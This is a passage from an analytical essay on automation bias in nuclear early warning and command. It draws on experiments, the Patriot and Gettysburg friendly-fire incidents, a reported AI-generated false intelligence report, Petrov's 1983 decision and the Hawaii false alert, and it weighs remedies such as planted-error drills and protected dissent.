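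The students who used the aid underrated it, putting its accuracy at about 82% on average when it was right 94% of the time. Overrating it therefore does not explain why they did not check it. A warning officer who knew the software's error rate might not check its output either. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, though this could be because people who catch more of the aid's mistakes also count more of them.

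Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. The aid was therefore a net benefit only if a mistake on one of those 12 events did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. In a nuclear warning centre the ratio would be far higher, because being slow to dismiss clutter does little harm compared with believing a false warning of attack.

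The automation was simple and dated from the 1990s, and the students had practised for ten minutes and had little at stake. Warning crews have far more training and know that false alarms happen. But the students could check the aid by glancing at an infallible gauge, while a warning officer may need minutes to find evidence, which may be ambiguous. So the percentages can't be used to predict how a warning crew would perform. The experiment does show that people can stop checking within about an hour, even when checking takes almost no effort and they know the machine makes mistakes.

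### Do training and experience protect people?

Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine display showed a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

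This experiment is the closest of the older ones to a missile warning, because trained pilots faced an urgent alarm and had other evidence they could check. But the displays resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, which has four engines and can fly on three. Shutting one down is a precaution with fairly minor consequences, more like starting a bomber's engines than ordering a launch. The experiment does not show that the pilots would have taken an irreversible action as readily.

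Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also studied pilots in computerised cockpits, found that some "remembered" signs they had expected but that had never appeared. A warning officer who made the same mistake could sincerely tell a threat conference that a warning had been confirmed when it had not. The other centres could correct the error only if they could see the sensor reports.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Radiologists read scans every day and often learn later which patients were ill,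 whereas no warning officer has ever had that kind of feedback about a nuclear attack.

### A little knowledge of AI

Whether people accept a machine's advice may also depend on how much they know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents identified aircraft, then could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system, which was described as either more or less competent.

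People who knew least about AI and had used it least were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a shallow grasp of a subject overestimate their competence. Respondents' willingness to rely on the advice also varied with how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

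The result suggests that a short course on AI could leave officers more reliant on it than no course would, but the survey can't establish this because it taught no one and only compared people who already differed in their knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and have no obvious reason to judge differently from the public. That is plausible for a quick identification task, but less so for warning officers who have rehearsed their procedures many times.

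The effect of an adviser's reputation probably carries over to nuclear command. An officer who hears that a program has passed extensive tests will reasonably rely on it more, but may also trust it to judge attacks, which the tests could not cover.

Some studies of "algorithm aversion", the tendency to discard good advice because it comes from a machine, however, suggest that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Real attacks are so rare that officers may expect a warning to be false, which could make them hard to fool but could also lead them to ignore a real attack. The pilots' response to the false fire alarm also shows that high stakes do not always make people cautious, especially when waiting seems dangerous too.

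In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) fear that users of an opaque nuclear warning system might defer to it in a crisis instead of using their own judgement. They also expect well-designed automation to reduce accidents and give leaders more time. They think the outcome depends on the interface and the operators' training and culture, as well as on the software.

### When a better machine brings no gain

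Let *e* be the number of errors the machine makes each year and *c* the share that its operator catches. The number that get through is then

*e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose the machine makes ten errors a year and the operator catches 90% of them, so one gets through. If engineers then cut the errors to one a year and the operator stops checking, one error a year still gets through.

More generally, if the operator used to catch a fraction *c* of the machine's errors and those errors fall by a factor of *k*, the operator must catch at least 1 − *k*(1 − *c*) of those that remain for no more to get through than before. The table gives this minimum for different cases.

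| Share caught before | Errors halved | Errors cut fivefold | Errors cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | none needed | none needed |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

When operators catch few of a machine's errors, a more reliable machine improves safety almost regardless of what they do. When they catch nearly all of them, a drop in vigilance can let more errors through than before, even though the machine makes fewer. American officers caught every known false warning of attack in 1979 and 1980, but there were too few false warnings to tell whether the officers' true catch rate was closer to 90% or 99%. If a new machine made a tenth as many errors, officers who had been catching 99% would have to catch at least 90% to keep more errors from getting through than before. If they had been catching 90%, the number getting through would not rise even if they stopped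 catching any.

The operator's catch rate would fall to zero only in the worst case. The students with the computer aid still rejected 35% of its wrong instructions. If the operator's catch rate dropped from 90% to 35%, a tenfold improvement in the machine's error rate would still reduce the errors that get through by about a third, far less than the 90% reduction an engineer might have promised.

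As a machine improves, officers could catch a smaller share of its errors even if they stayed as conscientious as ever, because the remaining errors are rarer and harder to recognise. Imagine a centre with one serious false alarm a year, five crews that share the shifts equally, and officers who serve for two years. About 67% of officers would finish their service without handling such an alarm. If the alarms came once a decade instead, about 96% would never handle one.

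The students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it, and they reported just as much effort. These results give little support to the common hope that automation will free people to concentrate on judgement.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues also provides direct evidence that skill can decline. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so something other than a loss of skill may explain part of the drop.

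Unlike these doctors, who practised their skill on real patients every day, warning officers have no real attacks to practise on and must learn to judge one from exercises and routine launches. If every exercise shows them the software's score from the start, they will never learn to judge an attack without it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two Patriot missile accidents in the Iraq war show how software faults, training and trust can combine to cause friendly fire. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify and engage targets automatically. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

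In the first accident, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded radio signals with them did not identify the Tornado as friendly. In the second accident, the battery's computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist.

Training made the first error harder to catch. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the US Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising general types of threat rather than identifying false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry thought if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

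It is hard to say how much of this was automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and they blame an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado may have trusted the machine too much, or they may have followed their training while believing they had seconds to live. A more sceptical crew would still have had little evidence to go on, especially as the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. But scepticism could have given them a reason to wait, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

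Patriot crews had to decide alone and within about a minute whether to fire at one target, so their decisions were more like the first precautions after a nuclear warning than a president's decision. But the accidents weaken the assumption that soldiers will be sceptical because lives are at stake. When an alarm suggests that the operators themselves are about to die, the danger gives them a reason to act.

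In a more recent accident, people did not notice a fault. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's displays labelled two returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the identification system were working properly. Staff in a warning centre would make the same mistake if they treated a missing radar report as evidence about missiles when the radar link had failed.

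### The Chinese ship

People can also pass on an AI error without knowing that anyone used AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

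CNN's account, as extracted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), relied on four anonymous sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

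Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial or government-owned, or what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

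This was an intelligence failure outside NC3 and involved no missile warning or nuclear forces. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls it an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although CNN's account does not establish what checks the analyst made. The label fits the commanders less well, because they seem to have trusted a familiar kind of official document, and nothing in the public account suggests they knew a machine had helped write it.

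The second use of AI may therefore have mattered as much as the first. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window might think to check it, but the same claim in the standard format looks like the work of a trained analyst. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on how uncertain their data are. She thinks that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of where the data came from. Readers also can't assume that a colleague's software meets the same standards as their own. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules.

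People discovered the error and called off the operation, but the public account does not explain what made them look again. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with the discovery, while CNN's own wording credits other officials. Without knowing what prompted the second look, nobody can judge whether a procedure for human oversight worked or the military was lucky. Officers also had longer to check a slow-moving ship than they would have to check a missile. If the false report had been about preparations for a nuclear attack, it could have stayed in the files and made the next false alarm more believable.

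### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tested several versions of this in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another learned that they had to, and a third learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

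Only the lesson on automation bias significantly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 out of six (43%), compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, and neither did adding a second crew member.

Nuclear procedures depend heavily on having more than one person present, so the second person's failure to help is a concern. But both members of each pair looked at the same screen, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The conferences of June 1980 worked better because the command centres had different data. If every centre receives the same AI score, adding people to the call may achieve little.

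Formal accountability has a similarly weak record, so a rule that makes a human responsible for a decision does not ensure that the human checks the machine's output. Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

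Drills with planted errors have better support. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail. The sample was small and the automation older, but the finding should apply to warning crews too, because drills let them experience errors that they would rarely see with a reliable machine.

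Planting errors in a live warning system is dangerous because a drill could cause another false alarm like the one in November 1979. Telling operators in advance prevents that confusion but removes the surprise needed to test whether they are paying attention. Instructors can avoid the danger by using a separate simulator, where they can still conceal which of the day's many alarms contain a software error.

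Such drills would also measure the catch rate, which the trade-off calculation depends on. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how they accept a machine's advice, but they have not tested the idea on people. In routine work, an officer who accepts everything a nearly perfect program suggests looks the same as one who checks everything and agrees. Planted errors would reveal the difference, but measuring the catch rate precisely takes many of them. By the rule of three, a crew that caught all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10% of errors.

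Showing operators how uncertain the software is could direct their attention to the cases that need it, but only if the uncertainty figures are accurate, and developers cannot check this for attack warnings. It would be more honest to warn operators when an event lies outside the conditions in which engineers have tested the software. Larwood and colleagues propose something similar but concede that software may have difficulty detecting such events.

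Explanations can make operators even less likely to question a machine, because they can make an answer more persuasive without providing a way to test it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. When the system also explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. The combined accuracy of person and AI was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

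Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), however, found that explanations reduced over-reliance among people solving mazes with AI help when the explanations made a hard maze easier to check. Participants could check a path by seeing whether it crossed a wall. A comparable display for a warning officer would lead directly to each sensor's own report.

An officer who makes a judgment before seeing the machine's answer forms an independent first opinion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this approach and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an answer and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a military that chose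 software based on operators' preferences might reject the ones that work best.

An officer judging a launch would also lose time, and in Blair's timeline the whole first assessment lasts only about three minutes. A centre could avoid most of the delay by having one officer judge the separate sensor reports while a colleague reads the AI's assessment, then having them compare conclusions before they report a level of confidence. If they disagreed, they would at least know that there was something to check, but the officer who hadn't seen the AI's assessment would need enough standing to hold out against a colleague and a machine that was nearly always right.

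## Overriding a machine's assessment during a crisis

To override a machine's assessment during a crisis, an officer must reject it, tell others, and have them act on that rejection down the chain of command. The best-known person to have done so is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who in 1983 judged an apparent American missile attack to be a false alarm. Keating presumes that people who call for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind.

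### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Petrov was the senior officer on the night shift at a warning centre outside Moscow when the alarm went off soon after midnight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) describe a period of high tension in which the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

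The centre received data from the Oko satellites, which watched American missile fields from elongated orbits. The satellites looked past the edge of the Earth, where a rocket's exhaust would stand out against dark space. The designers chose this view partly to avoid false alarms from reflected sunlight, but that night the sun, the satellite and high clouds lined up so that the reflection reached the sensors anyway. According to doc.surf's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*, engineers later corrected the error by comparing the data with those of a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator and sees the clouds from another angle.

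The computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the computer rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

He knew the machine unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and says the system entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He expected an American first strike to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. In the BBC interview, he said the alert's clarity also made him suspicious. A detection had to pass nearly thirty checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under the conditions that night. Colleagues who watched for missiles separately saw none, but by his account the procedure gave priority to the computer.

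The lack of a radar signal was probably not evidence of a false alarm when Petrov made his decision, although many retellings mention it and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists it among his reasons for doubt. Ground radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon. If Soviet radars needed about as long as American ones, they could have confirmed an attack only some ten minutes after launch. David Hoffman reported in the *Washington Post* in 1999 that Petrov made up his mind in less than five, when the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Petrov said he was sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded.

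Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in Petrov's own account he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. The call meant that the chain of command had his assessment as well as the computer's.

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. If he believed that at the time, reporting a plain malfunction was risky, because warning officers should pass on even fairly unlikely attacks. It would have been safer to report that the alarm was probably false and that radar could confirm this within minutes. Petrov is a good example of independent judgement, but a procedure that relied on officers to report a false alarm when they thought the odds were even would eventually suppress a real warning.

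### How much turned on one officer

Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that the outcome could have been worldwide nuclear war if the officer on duty had trusted the machine more. Specialists on Soviet forces have good reasons to doubt that so much depended on him.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Other officers at the General Staff would have judged any report of an attack. Hoffman reported that the launches appeared so quickly that an alert had already gone there automatically. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, although it had invested in the means to launch sooner. Within minutes, before any warhead could have landed, the radars would have failed to confirm the attack.

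The satellites' limitations gave commanders a reason for caution. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concluded that the system appears able to detect a massive attack but cannot be relied on to detect individual launches. It was therefore least suited to reporting an attack as small as five missiles.

A false report of an attack would have taken up some of the Soviet leaders' time and might have led them to raise the alert level, which the United States could have noticed. Petrov probably stopped the alarm from becoming more dangerous. The claim that he prevented a war is much weaker, and he does not seem to have made it himself. Most of the details of what he thought and did come from interviews he gave many years later.

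Stanislav Petrov's decision to distrust the Soviet early-warning system Oko in 1983 may be hard to repeat with better software. He doubted the warning because Oko was new and he knew its faults, and because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. An officer using a mature AI system would not have the first reason for doubt. If the system had learned from realistic simulated attacks, its false alarms might also look like plausible attacks, which would remove the second. Kania expects that an officer today would be considerably less willing to question the machine.

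### When launching would be justified

A warning officer decides what to report, and a president decides whether to launch, which requires far stronger evidence. The rule for setting an alert threshold also fits the president's choice if *F* now stands for the cost of launching on a false alarm and *M* for the cost of waiting during a real attack. With *p* as the probability that the attack is real, launching is justified only if

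*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *F* is 100 and *M* is 1, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%.

*F* is the harm from starting a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. *M* covers only the harm that waiting adds during a real attack, such as the loss of missiles in their silos, any damage that a prompt launch could have prevented, and the risk that nobody will be able to retaliate afterwards. It is easy to overstate *M* by including the deaths that the incoming warheads will cause whether or not the president launches.

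Of the possible harms from waiting, losing the ability to retaliate usually matters most in the argument. The expected loss is the probability that waiting would destroy that ability, multiplied by the value a leader places on it. If a leader values it at 100, as much as avoiding an accidental nuclear war, and ignores the other harms from waiting, the expected loss is 100 times that probability.

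| Illustrative case | Chance that waiting destroys the ability to retaliate | *M* | Probability of attack needed to justify launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines are safe and in contact | 1% | 1 | 99% |
| Communications may fail | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| Command may well not survive | 50% | 50 | 67% |
| Only an immediate launch is possible | 100% | 100 | 50% |

Submarines that can survive an attack and still receive orders keep *M* low. Fear of losing the president or the communication links raises *M*, even if the submarines are safe. In this table, though, even a leader who expects to lose everything by waiting needs a 50% chance that the attack is real.

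Valuing retaliation at 100 is generous. Once an attack has begun, retaliation may save few of the country's own people, and a leader who sees it mainly as revenge could reasonably value it at almost nothing, which would bring the threshold close to 100%. A leader who thinks retaliation could prevent further strikes, or who feels bound to carry out the threat that deterrence depends on, would value it more highly.

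An alarm rarely brings the probability of a real attack close to 99%. At the illustrative rates given earlier, only one alarm in 1,000 is real before anyone checks it. To reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an attack, a leader would need evidence 100,000 times more likely to appear in a real attack than in a false alarm. If a second sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, its confirmation is only about 1,000 times more likely in a real attack, which is 100 times too weak. An AI system could display "99%" at that point, but nobody could have tested that figure.

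AI can also lower the threshold without changing the warning system. Shanahan warns that software able to find an adversary's submarines and mobile missiles could erode that adversary's confidence in its ability to retaliate. That loss of confidence would raise *M* in the formula, giving the adversary's leaders reason to launch on weaker evidence.

### Why an officer might not object

The formula includes the harm to everyone, but an officer also has a career and reputation to protect, which can give them reason to choose differently.

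If an officer expects the blame for missing a real attack to be 1,000 times worse than the blame for passing on a false alarm, then by the same formula, reporting is the safer choice for the officer whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. This incentive is partly useful, because a warning desk should be sensitive. It becomes dangerous if the people higher up take the report to mean that the officer believes the attack is real, when the officer may simply have been unwilling to rule it out.

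Checklists strengthen the incentive to report a warning. An officer who makes a report required by the procedure shares the responsibility with whoever wrote it, but one who refuses bears the responsibility alone. Chatham House's *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (2023) notes that people tend to take the easiest option available and to follow social norms. For an officer with a warning on the screen, passing it on is both the easiest option and the norm. Petrov told the BBC that he had a civilian education, whereas his colleagues were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders.

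An officer who correctly overrides a machine may get little reward for it. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but they also questioned him intensely, and he later received a reprimand for failing to keep the log. He thought that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. Treatment like this can discourage other officers from dissenting, even if the service never forbids it.

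Even when a subordinate voices a doubt, a commander can go ahead despite it. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kania attributes this partly to a crew that trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to challenge it. The Navy's inquiry points to a different problem, because Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. One officer also warned that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the warning but still fired.

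A lone dissenter also has to contend with colleagues who agree with each other. Suppose each of three officers would wrongly believe a particular false alarm 10% of the time. If they judged independent evidence, all three would be wrong in about one of every 1,000 such alarms, but if they all accepted what the same display showed, all three would be wrong in about 100. Their agreement would sound equally convincing on a conference call in both cases, and the dissenter may not know how the others reached their view.

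Finally, the officer may have no way to prove the machine wrong before the deadline. The officer can say that the attack makes no sense or that the software is untested in these conditions, but colleagues can point to a precise score and several minutes of apparently consistent tracks. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) says that people in crises often decide by intuition, and recommends balancing it with reason and logic. An intuition that an alarm is false may deserve attention, especially if the person who has it knows the system, but it can be wrong as easily as an intuition that the alarm is real.

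### People who played the president

A president does not have to worry about promotion. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace institute, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit to study how people in that position might choose. The participant plays the president, who receives a warning of an incoming nuclear attack and has minutes to decide whether to retaliate before American land-based missiles are destroyed. Aides present three strike options. The simulation ends when the military aide displays the codes needed to order a strike.

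Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, reports that Weiner and Kütt collected their data from September to December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The programme's description does not give the number of participants.

Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds did, "even when warned of uncertainty or potential false alarms". Kütt had earlier told the *Guardian*, in an article reposted as ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*, that the great majority had chosen one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond". He was describing the participants so far, so the later figure may cover more people. The statements could also refer to different groups, since the research consisted of one experiment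 and two controlled observations.

Weiner said participants felt they were deciding under uncertainty. In her interview with Riles, she said that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and try to protect military assets more than human lives. That would fit the scenario, which presented the coming loss of the missiles as the deadline.

These results are suggestive, but they don't establish how likely a real president would be to launch on a false alarm. The participants were students and policy staff, and no lives were at stake in the simulation. A participant who launched may also have believed that the attack was almost certain, in which case launching did not necessarily violate the decision rule. One of the funders, Global Zero, campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, which makes full publication more important but is no reason to dismiss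 the work. The record for *Nuclear Biscuit*, in which Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the transcripts, lists no related publication.

The menu may also have influenced the choices. Weiner later tested this in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the menu included "don't launch" than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner concluded that people who picked that strike from the strikes-only menu had wanted to refuse but lacked the presence of mind to reject the whole menu.

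In another survey, the psychologist Paul Slovic, the former Strategic Command strike adviser Daniel Post and colleagues asked Americans about ending a war with Iran. They found that adding a deadlier option can make a strike more attractive. More respondents chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the list also included one that would kill two million. Some of them had declined to strike when the smaller attack was the only one offered. The respondents did not face a missile warning, but a president choosing from a card of small and large strikes would see the same kind of contrast.

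### Knowing an alarm is false and being able to cancel it

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned everyone in the state that a ballistic missile was on its way. Its staff knew almost at once that the warning was false, but took 38 minutes to correct it through the same system. The alert was a civil-defence message unconnected to nuclear forces. The incident is useful here because investigators published a minute-by-minute record of people trying to undo a false warning.

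The night shift was running a drill as the day shift arrived. The recorded message for the drill began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but one officer reported hearing only "This is not a drill". That officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm. This timeline comes from the state's investigation, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), and a statement by the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018).

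| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones receive the alert; staff tell the first caller that it is false |
| 8:09 | Staff tell the counties that there is no missile |
| 8:10 | The state's military chief confirms with US Pacific Command that nobody has launched a missile |
| 8:12 | A colleague tells the officer to cancel the alert; the officer does not respond, and another colleague takes over the mouse |
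| 8:13 | The cancellation goes out |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter |
| 8:26 | An official telephones the federal emergency agency, FEMA, and cannot get through |
| 8:30 | FEMA agrees that the agency can send a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The cancellation at 8:13 only stopped the system from sending the alert to more phones. People who had already received it got no all-clear, because nobody had prepared one. The staff had practised the alert checklist 26 times, but it contained no step for a false alert. They also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. A missile from North Korea would have taken roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a real attack would have been over before the correction arrived.

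The agency's drills made staff better at sending an alert but didn't prepare them to cancel one. Oliveira found that the planning staff had already seen the need for an all-clear message, but nobody had added one. Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs An Overhaul* (2018) reports that a second investigation found leaders had broken their own protocols by starting the drills without a plan for cancelling an alert.

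The right repair depends on what caused the error. The agency at first described a mistake during a routine test, and Oliveira recommended a clearer confirmation message asking whether the user wanted to send a live missile alert. But the Federal Communications Commission later concluded that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Someone who believes that would click "yes" again. On the day of the false alert, the agency introduced a rule requiring a second person's approval. That rule would probably have stopped the alert, because the others in the room had heard that it was an exercise.

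Hawaii could still withdraw its message after 38 minutes, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. In Blair's timeline, the president's order goes out at minute 17 and the first missiles leave their silos at minute 22, so a cancellation would have to be written, sent, received and authenticated within about five minutes to stop them all. Hawaii's staff took six minutes to send even an incomplete cancellation. Missile crews train much harder, but they would have to deal with two contradictory orders while believing that warheads were about to land on them.

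In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting missiles with a device that would let their owner destroy them in flight. This would give the owner up to half an hour more to cancel an attack. The usual objection is that an adversary who stole the code could disarm the whole force during a war. No country is publicly known to have fitted such devices to its operational nuclear missiles.

### Strengthening the power to refuse

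Anything that makes it easier to stop a mistaken launch may also delay or stop a valid order. How much that matters depends on *M*, so people who disagree about the remedies often disagree about whether surviving forces could still retaliate.

The easiest change is to the president's menu of options. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. This would not delay a president who wants to launch or give anyone else new power. The surveys tested members of the public, so the effect on a president is uncertain, but the change is so easy to make that even a small effect would justify it. "Pause and verify" would be more useful if the page also listed what evidence was still to come and when, such as the radar report due between minutes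 10 and 15.

#### Protected dissent

A military service could guarantee that no officer is penalized for reporting honest doubt about a warning, even if the attack turns out to be real. It could also require that the doubt reach the president along with the warning. The officer might need only thirty seconds to say that the radar has not confirmed the tracks, or that the software has never processed this type of missile.

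Giving every officer the power to block a warning would be much riskier. If ten officers each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a warning of a real attack, the chance that at least one of them blocked it would be about 18%. A right to be heard avoids this problem, though a president can ignore the officers' objections. That right also does little if everyone on the call is looking at the same output, so at least one officer should have the job of challenging the warning and a separate source of data to do it with.

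Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A sceptical officer who saw such a label would know where to start asking questions. Staff could attach it before a crisis, so it would take no time away from the decision.

#### A second decision-maker

Giving one person sole authority over nuclear use began partly as a restraint. In August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US military planned to use a third atomic bomb. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that President Truman told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. His decision allowed a civilian to refuse a nuclear strike, but it gave nobody the power to refuse the president. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that the ultimate constraint on nuclear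 use has been that leaders stayed calm in a crisis.

Suppose a president would wrongly launch on 20% of the false alarms that reached them and wrongly hold fire in 20% of real attacks. If a second person with the same error rates, judging independently, also had to approve a launch, wrongful launches would fall to 4% of false alarms, but wrongful refusals would rise to 36% of real attacks. If a wrongful launch is 100 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal (*F* = 100, *M* = 1), the second vote does more good than harm unless an attack is already more than 99% certain. If the two errors are equally harmful (*F* = *M* = 100), the second vote helps only when the probability of an attack is below 50%.

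The benefit depends on the second person's independence. If both people hear the same briefing and always reach the same conclusion, adding the second vote leaves the error rates at 20%. The second person must also be available, and advisers have not always been. If nobody could launch without the defence secretary, an attacker could try to prevent a launch by killing the secretary. Naming several eligible officials would reduce that danger, but staff would still need time to connect one of them and explain the situation.

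Most proposals avoid the problem by exempting emergencies. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary and the attorney general should certify an order for nuclear first use. Post told NTI's *Risky Business* that procedures could require wide consultation before a president started a nuclear exchange, and that there is "little benefit to sole presidential authority" when time is not critical. These are sensible checks on an impulsive president, but a convincing false alarm looks like an emergency, so a launch in response to one would be exempt. To cover false alarms, a second-approval rule would also have to apply to launch on warning, which a government that considers prompt launch essential is unlikely to accept.

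#### Prepared cancellation

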